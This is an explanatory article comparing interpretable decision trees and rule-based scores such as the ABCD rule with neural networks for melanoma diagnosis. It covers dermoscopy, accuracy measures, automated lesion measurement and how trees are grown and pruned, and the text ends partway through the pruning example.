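# Decision trees and deep neural networks for melanoma diagnosis: interpretability and accuracy

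## Melanoma diagnosis and the two kinds of classifier

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that give skin its colour. It makes up a small share of skin cancers but causes most of the deaths from them. It often looks like a naevus, an ordinary benign mole. To help doctors tell the two apart, researchers have built software that classifies a lesion (any patch of skin that looks unlike its surroundings) as probably malignant or probably benign.

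Some melanoma classifiers apply decision rules to features, which are numbers or categories that describe the lesion or the patient, such as diameter, colour count or age. Others are neural networks that compute a score directly from the pixels of a photograph. A doctor can check a short set of rules line by line, but nobody can check a network's millions of learned numbers that way. Much of the debate is about how much less accurate, if at all, checkable classifiers are, and what doctors and patients gain from being able to check them.

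### How doctors examine a suspicious mole

*Application of Machine Learning in Melanoma Detection* (Al Zegair, Naranpanawa and colleagues, 2023) describes an examination with up to three steps. A clinician looks at the skin with the naked eye, examines doubtful lesions by dermoscopy, and takes a biopsy if doubt remains. In the first step, the clinician also looks at the patient's other moles. One person's moles tend to resemble each other, so a mole that fits none of the usual patterns, the "ugly duckling", is suspicious.

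Dermoscopy is examination of the skin through a lit lens that magnifies about ten times. With the instrument used in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy* (Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues, 1994), the clinician first wets the skin with oil or disinfectant, which makes the outer horny layer more translucent. This reveals colours and structures that the naked eye misses, including dots, globules, streaks and a mesh of pigment lines.

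*How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin* (2018), a Cochrane review, pooled studies comparing dermoscopy with the naked eye. Doctors who examined patients in person detected 92% of melanomas with dermoscopy and 76% without it, with false alarms on 20% of the other lesions in both cases. Among 1,000 lesions that include 120 melanomas, that means finding 110 instead of 91. Doctors who judged from dermoscopic photographs alone detected 81%. This is the closer comparison for image classifiers, which also have only the photograph, although the photograph studies used different lesions with a higher share of melanomas. Almost all the studies took place in referral clinics, so the figures may not hold for family doctors.

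A biopsy is the most reliable way to diagnose melanoma. The doctor cuts out all or part of the lesion, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Researchers treat the pathologist's diagnosis as the true label and score doctors and software against it. For lesions without a biopsy, they mostly rely on follow-up and count a mole as benign if it stays unremarkable over time.

The label is a pathologist's judgement. In a reproducibility study that *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* cites, pathologists agreed only 50% of the time on cases that lay between a severely abnormal naevus and a thin early melanoma. They agreed much more often on clearly benign or malignant tissue. At Massachusetts General Hospital, researchers reread samples from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis, and classified about a third of the former atypical naevi as melanomas. A classifier's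 apparent error on a borderline lesion may therefore reflect only a disagreement between pathologists.

A missed melanoma has time to spread. According to SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, five-year survival, leaving out deaths from other causes, is 100% for melanomas still confined to their original site, 76% for those that have reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% for those that have reached distant parts of the body. Treatment has improved the last figure, which was 16% in the mid-1990s according to *Cancer statistics, 2026*. SEER projects 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths in the United States in 2026.

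The difference in survival between stages probably overstates what early detection achieves. New cases in SEER's longest-running registries rose from 8.8 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 28.3 in 2023, while the death rate was about 2 per 100,000 in both years. Better treatment explains some of this divergence. Some of the added cases may also be early lesions that would never have killed anyone, and counting them raises the survival figure for localised disease.

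A needless biopsy leaves a scar and uses clinic time and money, as İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (2024). Cochrane adds patient anxiety to these harms. Doctors accept many needless biopsies. In *Melanoma Clues Beyond Dermoscopic Patterns*, they removed 3.6 lesions from the trunk for every melanoma found there, and 2.0 from most other parts of the body. For lesions of 4 mm or less, *Melanoma Detection in Pigmented Lesions ≤ 6 mm Selected for Excision* reports 13.6 removed per melanoma.

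### The ABCD rule and the seven-point checklist

Beginners find dermoscopic images hard to read, so in the 1990s dermatologists developed scoring rules simple enough to work out on paper. Under the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, the clinician scores four features, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

| Criterion | What the clinician counts | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry (A) | Axes, out of two at right angles, across which colour or structure differs | 0–2 | 1.3 |
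| Border (B) | Segments, out of eight, in which the pigment pattern ends abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 |
| Colour (C) | Colours present: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1–6 | 0.5 |
| Differential structures (D) | Structures present: network, homogeneous areas, dots, globules, streaks | 1–5 | 0.5 |

The total, 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D, runs from 1.0 to 8.9. A lesion counts as a melanoma if it scores above 5.45 and as benign if it scores below 4.75. A lesion between those scores is suspicious, and the doctor should remove it. One naevus in the study by Nachbar and colleagues had no asymmetry, no abrupt border, two colours and three structures, so it scored 0 + 0 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5. A melanoma with asymmetry on one axis, an abrupt border all the way round, three colours and four structures scored 1.3 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 5.6. If the clinician had counted one colour fewer, that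 melanoma would have scored 5.1 and been classed as suspicious.

Researchers derived the weights from a statistical analysis of 31 features in 157 patients with confirmed diagnoses. They found that four features were enough to classify more than 92% of the lesions correctly. Asymmetry has the largest weight because it best separates melanomas from benign lesions. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* reports that in the original work, 96% of melanomas were asymmetric on both axes, compared with 24% of benign lesions.

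Nachbar and colleagues then tried the rule on new patients, scoring 172 melanocytic lesions (naevi and melanomas) before surgeons removed them. With the 5.45 threshold, the rule correctly classified 64 of 69 melanomas and 93 of 103 naevi, compared with 58 and 89 for clinicians working without it. The five melanomas below 5.45 all scored above 4.75, so all would still have been removed. The conditions favoured the rule, since the study included only lesions that surgeons removed and Wilhelm Stolz, a co-author, had introduced the rule.

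*Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry* describes an older naked-eye rule with the same initials, which a New York University group put forward in 1985. In that rule, D stands for a diameter above 6 mm.

The seven-point checklist is simpler. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* gives it in its current vocabulary. Three major signs earn 2 points each: an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish area over part of the lesion) and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. Four minor signs earn 1 point each: irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular pigmentation, and regression structures, which are areas where the tumour has receded. Three points or more mean melanoma. A blue-white veil alone therefore falls short, and a veil with irregular streaks does not. (The Glasgow checklist, also with seven points, is a separate naked-eye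 tool.)

The checklist did worse in long-term use than in the studies that introduced it. Haenssle, Korpas and colleagues, in *Seven-point checklist for dermatoscopy* (2010), followed 688 high-risk patients for ten years and found 127 melanomas. Of these, 79 (62%) reached three points, compared with 78% to 95% in earlier studies of previously collected images. Doctors removed the other 48 for reasons outside the checklist, such as the lesion's history or a change between digital images from successive visits. Of the benign lesions, 97% scored below three points.

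It is uncertain whether such rules make trained doctors more accurate. A Cochrane review found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors who used a named algorithm and those who did not, but its estimate for in-person examination was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The reviewers thought the rules might be most useful for training and for less expert observers. Dermatologists had explicit, numerical and checkable rules for melanoma well before neural networks were used to classify skin images.

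### Trees, ensembles and neural networks

A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions about features, with a verdict at the end of each path. Nachbar and colleagues used a similar procedure, written by hand, to decide which lesions the ABCD rule applied to. A pigment network, regular streaks or brown globules marked a lesion as melanocytic. Red lakes indicated a growth of blood vessels, pale pore-like openings a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth), and areas shaped like maple leaves a basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer). They classed all remaining lesions as melanocytic. In a learned tree, an algorithm chooses the questions and their cut-offs from labelled examples, but the user can still follow a patient's path through the tree and see each question that led to the verdict.

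A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. In a random forest, each tree gives its output independently, and the forest takes the majority vote or the average. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ensembles are usually more accurate than a single tree. Each tree is still readable, but the classification depends on all of them together, and reading hundreds of trees does not give a doctor a reason they could evaluate.

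A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image from its pixels using millions of learned weights. Earlier image software relied on features that people had chosen, such as texture, colour and border. A CNN learns its own features during training, and İsmail Mendi and colleagues point out that training tunes them to whatever measure of success the developers have set. These features may not match any sign that dermatologists have named. Vision transformers, a newer design, divide the image into patches and compute relations between them, and they are no easier to interpret.

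Large ensembles and CNNs are both black boxes because a person cannot follow how they get from input to output, even with full access to the model. An interpretable model, such as the ABCD score or a small decision tree, uses a calculation that a person can read and check. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a model's output that a second method produces after training. A common form is a heat map, which colours the parts of the photograph that most affected the model's output.

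An interpretable model's explanation is the calculation that produced its diagnosis, so a doctor can see how the model reached it. A heat map only approximates how a neural network reached its diagnosis. It can misrepresent the network even when the diagnosis is correct, and it can look reasonable when the diagnosis rests on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, such as a ruler in the photograph. Anyone can check an interpretable model's sum, but as the 5.6 melanoma above illustrates, the sum depends on a person or program having counted the colours correctly.

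### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it correctly leaves alone. Neither figure tells a patient how worrying a flag is, because that depends also on how common melanoma is among the lesions examined. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity runs on 1,000 lesions, of which 10 are melanomas:

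| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 207 lesions, including 9 of the 10 melanomas, so about one flagged lesion in 23 is a melanoma. If 120 of the 1,000 lesions were melanomas, as in Cochrane's illustration, the same classifier would flag 284 lesions, of which 108 (38%) would be melanomas. In the study by Nachbar and colleagues, where 40% of the melanocytic lesions were melanomas, 85% of the flagged lesions were melanomas. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading when melanoma is rare, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the lesions in the table.

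Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a lesion is flagged. Lowering the ABCD threshold from 5.45 to 4.75 would have raised sensitivity in that study from 93% to 100%, but more benign moles would have been removed. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Melanomas in the same study had an average ABCD score of 6.79 and benign moles 4.27, each with a standard deviation of just under 1. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the AUC would be about 0.97. Because the AUC compares one malignant lesion with one benign lesion at a time, it does not depend on how rare melanoma is. A classifier with an excellent AUC can therefore still produce mostly false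 alarms when melanoma is rare.

İsmail Mendi and colleagues describe several public image collections that researchers can use to train and test classifiers. The ISIC archive, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, holds the images from a series of public competitions. These had 900 training images in 2016 and 33,126 in 2020, and later added about 400,000 small crops from whole-body photographs. HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopic images of seven types of skin lesion, from a clinic in Queensland and a university department in Vienna. PH2 contains 200 dermoscopic images from a Portuguese hospital, with experts' notes on signs such as asymmetry, colours and streaks. Melanomas make up 20% of PH2 and about 30% of the 2016 ISIC set, compared with 1% in the worked example, so the share of flags that are correct would be much higher on either collection than in a clinic that checks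 every mole.

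## Turning a skin lesion into measurements

A decision tree works only with the features it receives. A doctor can compare every question in the tree with the lesion on the patient's skin if the features are an asymmetry score and a count of colours. If they are statistics about neighbouring pixels, the doctor can still follow the path through the tree but cannot tell whether its questions make medical sense. Doctors who use the ABCD rule measure by eye, whereas software has to identify which pixels in the photograph belong to the lesion before it can measure anything.

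### Finding the border

Segmentation labels every pixel in an image as lesion or skin, producing a mask. McGill, Khreis and Radaideh (2026), in *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments*, describe a simple version. Their program converts a dermoscopic photograph to greyscale, blurs it slightly and applies Otsu's method, which finds the brightness cut-off that splits the pixels into the two most uniform groups. It labels the darker group as lesion, then smooths the mask, fills small holes and keeps the largest region. This method assumes that the lesion is much darker than the skin around it. That was true of their 1,000 images, but it would not be true of a melanoma with little pigment. The smoothing may also erase small notches that a border measurement should pick up.

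Neural networks can draw the lesion's outline too. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, use a small network to make a rough mask and a larger general-purpose model to refine it. The networks are black boxes, but a doctor can check an outline by looking at it, so using them here harms interpretability less than using them for the diagnosis would.

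The rough masks scored 0.89 on the Dice coefficient against the reference masks. Dice is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1 and outlines that don't overlap score 0. Two people outlining the same lesion often agree less than that. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) collected 2,394 dermoscopic images that at least two annotators had outlined, and found a mean Dice of 0.78 between pairs of outlines. Two circles with the same centre score 0.78 when one is 20% narrower than the other. In 23 images the outlines did not overlap at all. The 0.89 may also overstate the network's accuracy, because Zheng and colleagues measured it on the ISIC 2018 images, and some of the reference masks for that competition came from an earlier algorithm whose output a human expert had merely accepted.

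Annotators agree less on the outlines of malignant lesions than on those of benign ones. In *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025), the same three researchers report a mean Dice of 0.753 for malignant lesions and 0.791 for benign ones. The difference is small compared with the variation between images, but statistically significant. Irregular borders, which are a sign of melanoma, are also hard to trace.

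### Asymmetry, border, colour and size

Take an invented lesion, photographed at 20 pixels per millimetre. Its mask contains 9,600 pixels, or 24 mm².

To measure asymmetry, McGill and colleagues rotate the mask until its long axis is horizontal and fold it along each of its two axes. They divide the area where the halves overlap by the area the halves cover together, and subtract the result from 1. A difference above 0.15 adds one point. When the invented lesion is folded along its long axis, the halves share 11.2 mm² and together cover 12.8 mm², a difference of 0.125. Folded across the long axis, they share 10 mm² and cover 14 mm², a difference of 0.286, so the lesion scores one point out of two. This method compares only outlines, whereas a clinician using the ABCD rule also looks for differences in colour and structure. In *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*,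 Defresne, Coutier and colleagues also compare the colours of the two halves.

A common measure of border irregularity is P²/(4πA), where P is the perimeter and A the area. It equals 1 for a circle and increases as the perimeter gets longer relative to the area. The invented lesion has a perimeter of 21 mm, so it scores 441/(4π × 24) = 1.46. A smooth oval of the same length and area would score 1.11, so most of the excess over 1 comes from notches in the border. Defresne and colleagues avoid penalising ovals by measuring how far the border falls inside the lesion's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around it.

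Neither measure corresponds to the B of the dermoscopic ABCD rule, which counts places where the pigment ends abruptly. McGill and colleagues measure this by comparing the brightness just inside and just outside the border in eight directions and counting the directions in which the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) instead raises the border score when the edge is blurred, following the naked-eye description of a ragged, notched or blurred border. A sharp edge can therefore raise the "border score" in one program and lower it in another, so a doctor who sees this feature in a tree needs to know which definition the program uses.

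Programs also define colour in different ways. McGill and colleagues group the lesion's pixels into clusters of similar colour, drop the smallest clusters, merge those that look nearly alike and count the rest. Two shades that a clinician might call light brown can therefore count as two colours. Defresne and colleagues instead assign each small region to a colour on a list that dermatologists drew up. Zheng and colleagues calculate the standard deviations of hue, saturation and brightness, which measure how much the colouring varies but not whether any is blue or red.

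Size is the simplest measurement. The invented lesion is 144 pixels long, or 7.2 mm, which exceeds the 6 mm limit of the naked-eye rule. Converting pixels to millimeters requires a known scale, which many photographs lack. The multi-task framework leaves its size measurement in pixels, so the value changes with the camera and the cropping.

The remaining part of the dermoscopic score is the number of structures. McGill and colleagues use a separate test for each. For example, they report dots or globules if a blob detector finds at least three round spots, and a pigment network if the dark lines have more than 20 branching points. Zheng and colleagues leave structures out because they lacked detailed expert annotations of them. Suppose the program finds three structures in the invented lesion, along with three colours and three abrupt border segments:

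| Feature | Measured value | Contribution to the ABCD score |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Differences of 0.125 and 0.286, so 1 point | 1.3 |
| Abrupt border | 3 of 8 directions | 0.3 |
| Colour | 3 colours | 1.5 |
| Structures | 3 structures | 1.5 |
| Border irregularity | 1.46 | Not used |
| Longest diameter | 7.2 mm | Not used |
| Total | | 4.6 (benign) |

Suppose a second program includes a pale patch of 0.8 mm² on one side of the long axis, with no match on the other. The halves still share 11.2 mm² but now cover 13.6 mm², so the difference rises to 0.176 and adds a second asymmetry point. The score becomes 5.9, and the verdict changes from benign to melanoma, skipping "suspicious". The two masks have a Dice score of 0.98, much closer agreement than annotators usually reach. A tree that used the raw differences instead of the points would avoid this jump, although it would have its own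 cut-offs.

Measurement errors like this may explain much of the poor result reported by McGill and colleagues. They gave the four scores and the total to standard classifiers, and the best classified 59.5% of images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that five numbers capture too little of the image. But when clinicians in the study by Nachbar and colleagues assessed the same four features by eye, the rule classified 91% of lesions correctly. The lesions differed, and McGill's collection includes skin cancers that the ABCD rule does not cover, but the gap still suggests that much of the information is lost in the automatic measurement rather than in the formula. *Learning Superpixel Ensemble and Hierarchy Graphs for Melanoma Detection* (2026) reports 96.6% accuracy for another automated ABCD score on ISIC 2017 images. Results for an automated ABCD rule are therefore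 hard to interpret without details of the measuring program and the test images.

No single measurement is enough for a diagnosis. Defresne and colleagues found that malignant lesions tended to have fewer axes of symmetry, borders further from the convex hull and more colours than benign lesions, but the two groups overlapped on all three measures.

### The biomarkers of Gareau and colleagues

Gareau, Browning and colleagues (2020) made a more ambitious attempt to turn dermatologists' signs into numbers in *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues*. Their imaging biomarkers are numbers that software calculates from the photograph and that tend to be higher for melanomas than for naevi. They tested these biomarkers on 113 melanomas and 236 naevi from a Barcelona clinic, all of them hard cases because the researchers included only lesions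 without a clearly benign pattern under dermoscopy.

The colour count biomarker is the number of colours the program finds in a lesion, out of light brown, dark brown, black, red, blue-grey and white. Blue-grey and white share one entry in the formula. The researchers marked examples of each colour by hand and calculated its typical ratios of red to blue, red to green and blue to green. The program gives a pixel a colour if all three of its ratios lie within one standard deviation of that colour's averages. It checks the colours in the order listed, from least to most suspicious, and a later match replaces an earlier one, so a pixel that matches both dark brown and blue-grey is labelled blue-grey.

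Ratios make the count less sensitive to the strength of the light. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 150, 100 and 60 has a red-to-blue ratio of 2.5. The ratio stays the same if the light is halved and the values fall to 75, 50 and 30. But neutral black and neutral white both have ratios of 1, so the program can distinguish black areas from white ones only if their tints differ.

The program treats a blue-white veil, one of the major signs on the seven-point checklist, as a yes-or-no biomarker and records "yes" if it finds blue-grey or white in the lesion. To show a doctor where the blue is, the software divides each pixel's blue value by its red value, uses Otsu's method to pick a cut-off, and colours the pixels above it on the photograph. The doctor can see at once whether the marked area looks blue. However, Otsu's method always produces a cut-off, even for a lesion that is brown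 throughout, so the overlay shows the bluest part of a lesion, which may not be blue.

**Edge sharpness.** The program reads the brightness along lines that cross the border from dark lesion to bright skin. It fits an S-shaped curve to each line, adjusting the curve's minimum, maximum and steepness to match the measured brightness as closely as possible. An edge where the brightness rises from 60 to 160 over 0.2 mm is five times as steep as one with the same rise over 1 mm. Melanomas had sharper edges than naevi on average, which agrees with the dermoscopic rule. Their sharpness also varied more around the outline, and the curve fitted them less well.

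A radial sweep turns a line from the lesion's centre to its border through a full circle, like a clock hand. At each angle the program calculates the average brightness along the line. One biomarker is the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages, divided by their mean. An evenly coloured mole with averages of 98, 100, 102 and 100 at four angles would score 0.04, and a patchy lesion with averages of 60, 120, 80 and 140 would score 0.8. Another biomarker is the average change from one angle to the next. In *The Impact of Melanoma Imaging Biomarker Cues on Detection Sensitivity and Specificity*, Agüero, Buchanan and colleagues (2024) later showed clinicians the sweep as a "clock-sweep melanoma radar" drawn over the photograph.

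Seven biomarkers used all the colour channels together. The other 41 used one channel at a time, so the researchers calculated each of them in red, green and blue, giving 130 entries in total. They tested every entry separately for a difference between melanomas and naevi, and kept those with a p-value below 0.05. If a biomarker passed in several channels, they kept only the best channel. This left 38 biomarkers: four multicolour, nine red, seven green and 18 blue.

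This selection has two weaknesses. With 130 tests at that threshold, six or seven entries would pass by chance even if none were related to melanoma. More seriously, the researchers chose the biomarkers using all 349 lesions, and only then split the lesions repeatedly into training and test sets. The test lesions had already influenced the choice of biomarkers, so the resulting AUC of 0.71 is probably somewhat too high. The CNN, which had an AUC of 0.67, had no comparable advantage.

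Doctors cannot interpret all 38 biomarkers. Several measure how badly the edge curve fits, but average only over the directions in which the fitting program had not converged after 200 steps, which a doctor cannot see on a patient's skin. The single-channel biomarkers are a milder problem, since a doctor sees the colours together and not the blue channel alone. The program that Gareau and colleagues built for clinicians highlights only biomarkers with unusually high or low values, because the dermatologists who tried it could take in only a few at a time.

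### Texture features that a doctor cannot recognise

Many classifiers use general-purpose texture statistics, such as those computed from a co-occurrence matrix. This matrix is a table with a row and a column for each shade of grey. Each cell holds the number of times a pixel of the row's shade lies next to a pixel of the column's shade. In a smooth area, nearly all the counts fall on or near the diagonal, and in a speckled area they spread out. Software then reduces the table to summary numbers such as entropy, which is high when the counts are widely spread.

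A local binary pattern compares each pixel with its neighbours, writing 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If the pixel's value is 100 and its eight neighbours are 120, 115, 90, 80, 85, 95, 105 and 130, the code is 11000011. The features record how often each code occurs in the image. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the codes unchanged, which is useful when lighting varies.

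Lee, Mendes and colleagues, in *Dermoscopic assisted diagnosis in melanoma*, calculated 166 features from 104 dermoscopic images. Only 11 described shape. The rest included 13 co-occurrence statistics, 59 local binary patterns and 75 statistics from filters that respond to edges, spots and ripples. A selection algorithm ranked the features, and the researchers gave 42 of the best to a tree-building program. The finished tree used nine texture features and eccentricity, which measures how elongated a lesion is.

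Lee and colleagues present the tree as their most comprehensible model, and it is in the sense that anyone can trace a lesion's path through it. They also argue that co-occurrence statistics help distinguish a typical pigment network from an atypical one, so the numbers may correspond to a sign that dermatologists know. But they acknowledge that texture features usually describe patterns too complex for experts to observe directly. A doctor who disagrees with the tree's classification can find the split that led to it but cannot judge whether the lesion was sent down the wrong branch. The tree would be more useful to doctors if someone showed that a high value on a given texture feature goes with an atypical network.

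Some methods make the inputs even harder to interpret. *Learning Superpixel Ensemble and Hierarchy Graphs for Melanoma Detection* describes a system that compresses texture, gradient and colour features with principal component analysis before passing them to a random forest. Each input to the forest is then a weighted mixture of all the original features, so even a colour measurement that a doctor would understand no longer appears on its own.

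### Lesions that the software cannot measure

Gareau and colleagues discarded 319 of their 668 images (48%). Their software needs a complete lesion with some normal skin around it, so it could not handle lesions that ran past the edge of the picture, or images with hair, ink marks or air bubbles. The researchers also excluded extreme lesions, such as ulcerated or nodular ones. The software failed to compute at least one biomarker in each discarded image. The CNN could still process these images, but its diagnoses were not necessarily right, since ink on the skin can act as a shortcut.

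An accuracy figure from the remaining images applies only to lesions that the software can measure. A clinic has to do something with the others. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on measurable lesions, and 48% of both melanomas and benign lesions are unmeasurable:

| What the clinic does with unmeasurable lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the calculation | 90% | 80% |
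| Flags them all | 95% | 42% |
| Flags none of them | 47% | 90% |

Gareau and colleagues suggest flagging excluded lesions, just as dermatologists tend to remove a lesion when in doubt. In the example above, automatically flagging 10% of lesions would give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 72%. They think the method could be useful in clinics if exclusions fell below 10%, and they propose taking a new photograph or removing the hair. *Segmentation and ABCD rule extraction for skin tumors classification* (2021) describes software that removes hair from the image before locating the border.

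The exclusions could shift the reported accuracy in either direction. Removing messy images probably makes the task easier, but removing ulcerated or nodular melanomas could make it harder, because they may be easier to recognise than flat ones. Comparing a biomarker method with a CNN on only the remaining images also leaves out one of the CNN's practical advantages, that it can score nearly any photograph.

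Other studies filter images too. Zheng and colleagues excluded images with ambiguous borders or severe artefacts from their training set, and Agüero and colleagues dropped the 30% of their images with the fewest pixels. Some images may also be missing part of the lesion, since 1,129 of about 17,700 masks in Abhishek and colleagues' collection touched the edge of the picture.

### Lighting, cameras and skin tone

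Gareau and colleagues had to retrain their method for each population. In their earlier New York images, 35 biomarkers separated melanomas from naevi, and in the Barcelona images 38 did, but often in different colour channels. The biomarker that ranked first in the blue channel in New York was stronger in the green channel in Barcelona. The two clinics used different dermatoscopes and had different patients, so the cause of the shift is unclear. A tree with a cut-off on a blue-channel measurement could therefore be valid in one clinic and misleading in another, and a doctor could not tell this from the tree alone.

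The evidence that the camera and the light matter is clearer. If a bluish lamp raises the blue value of the pixel in the colour-count example from 60 to 75, the pixel's red-to-blue ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.0, and the program may name a different colour. Colour-constancy algorithms try to undo this by estimating the colour of the light from the image and rescaling the channels. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on 482 images from several sources in which this correction raised a classifier's sensitivity from 71.0% to 79.7% and its specificity from 55.2% to 76%. The classifier used only colour features, so the correction probably helped it more than it would help classifiers that also use other features.

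The effect of skin tone is less certain, but there are good reasons to expect one. Abhishek and colleagues list varying skin tones as one thing that makes segmentation difficult. A mole stands out less on dark skin, so a brightness cut-off is more likely to misplace the border, on which every later measurement depends. A fixed threshold for abrupt edges would also count fewer of them where the contrast is lower. Colour correction may not help and could do harm, because an algorithm that assumes the average colour of a scene is grey cannot distinguish brown skin from yellowish light. Gareau and colleagues warn that training images do not always represent all skin types. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to report, for each skin tone, the classifier's accuracy and the number of lesions it cannot measure.

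## Growing, reading and checking a decision tree

A tree-building program starts from a table with one row per lesion. Each row holds the lesion's features, such as its colour count and diameter, and the pathologist's diagnosis. The program finds its own questions by scoring every one it can form from the table.

### Choosing the questions

The program starts with all the lesions in one group and tries every way of dividing it in two with a question about one feature, such as "is the diameter at most 6 mm?" It needs to try only one cut-off between each pair of neighbouring values, so 112 lesions with 33 features give at most 111 × 33 = 3,663 questions. The program keeps the question that best separates melanomas from benign lesions, then repeats the search inside each new group. It stops dividing a group when all its lesions have the same diagnosis or the tree reaches a size limit. That group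 becomes an end node, labelled with the most common diagnosis among its lesions.

Computer scientists call this method greedy because the program picks the best question at each step and never reconsiders it. The best-known tree-building programs, CART and C4.5, are both greedy.

To compare questions, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. If p is the share of melanomas in the group, the two usual measures are:

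- Entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
- Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Entropy and Gini impurity are both 0 when every lesion in a group has the same diagnosis, and highest when melanomas make up half the group, at 1 for entropy and 0.5 for Gini impurity. Gini impurity is also the chance that two lesions picked at random from the group have different diagnoses, if the first goes back before the second pick.

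Take 100 invented lesions, of which 20 are melanomas, and the question "does the lesion contain blue-grey?"

| Group | Lesions | Melanomas | Entropy | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 100 | 20 | 0.722 | 0.320 |
| Blue-grey present | 30 | 16 | 0.997 | 0.498 |
| Blue-grey absent | 70 | 4 | 0.316 | 0.108 |
| Average of the two groups, weighted by size | | | 0.520 | 0.225 |

The weighted entropy is 0.3 × 0.997 + 0.7 × 0.316 = 0.520. The question lowers the entropy by 0.202, which is its information gain. Entropy falls overall because the larger group is now almost free of melanomas, even though the blue-grey group is more mixed than the original 100 lesions.

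Information gain favours questions that break the lesions into many small groups. If the program could divide the 100 lesions by patient number, every group would hold one lesion and the gain would be the full 0.722, but the tree would be useless for new patients. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the group sizes, which gives the gain ratio. For blue-grey, with groups of 30 and 70, the ratio is 0.202/0.881 = 0.229, which is higher than the 0.722/6.644 = 0.109 for patient number.

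Counting wrong verdicts can miss the value of a question. Suppose a question divides the same lesions into two groups of 50, with 18 melanomas in one and 2 in the other. Most lesions in both groups are benign, so the tree still misses all 20 melanomas and the error count is unchanged. But entropy falls by 0.129. The split is useful because a later question can look for melanomas in the first group. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared the measures on 109 public datasets and found that greedy trees were significantly more accurate with entropy or Gini impurity than with error counts.

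### Making a missed melanoma cost more

Suppose the program divides each of the two groups once more, using asymmetry for the lesions with blue-grey and diameter for the others. The tree now has four end nodes:

| End node | Lesions | Melanomas | Verdict if all errors count equally | Verdict if a missed melanoma counts as 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-grey, asymmetric on both axes | 18 | 14 | Melanoma | Melanoma |
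| Blue-grey, not asymmetric on both axes | 12 | 2 | Benign | Melanoma |
| No blue-grey, wider than 6 mm | 25 | 4 | Benign | Melanoma |
| No blue-grey, 6 mm or less | 45 | 0 | Benign | Benign |

When both kinds of error count equally, the tree flags 14 of the 20 melanomas and 4 of the 80 benign lesions, for a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. In the third node, calling every lesion benign produces 4 errors and calling every lesion a melanoma produces 21, so the node is labelled benign. If each missed melanoma counts as 10 false alarms, the comparison becomes 40 against 21 and the label changes to melanoma. With this weighting, the tree flags all 20 melanomas and 35 benign lesions, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 56%. In general, if a missed melanoma counts as c false alarms, the weighted error is lowest when the tree flags every node in which the share of melanomas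 exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 9% for c = 10.

Anyone who reads the tree can see this choice and argue about it. A hospital could keep the same questions and change only the verdicts.

The weight given to each type of error can also influence which questions the program chooses. *C5.0*, the tutorial for C4.5's successor program, has an example with thyroid patients. When all errors counted equally, the tree had 14 end nodes. When classing a thyroid patient as healthy counted five times as much, the tree had 21. On 1,000 new cases, the second tree made eight errors instead of four, but it no longer classed any thyroid patient as healthy.

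### Pruning

A greedy program can keep adding questions until every end node is pure, even if the last ones only reflect chance details of the training lesions. C4.5 and C5.0 therefore grow a large tree first and then prune it, replacing branches with end nodes where the extra questions probably do not help.

Suppose a group of 20 lesions contains one melanoma, and two further questions isolate it. The result is three pure end nodes, with 12 benign lesions, 7 benign lesions and the melanoma. These make no errors on the training lesions, but C4.5 does not take this at face value. It assumes a pessimistic error rate for each node, which is the highest rate that would still produce so few errors 25% of the time. For a node with n lesions and no errors, that rate is 1 − 0.25^(1/n):

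| End node | Pessimistic error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 benign lesions | 10.9% | 1.3 |
| 7 benign lesions | 18.0% | 1.3 |
| 1 melanoma | 75.0% | 0.75 |
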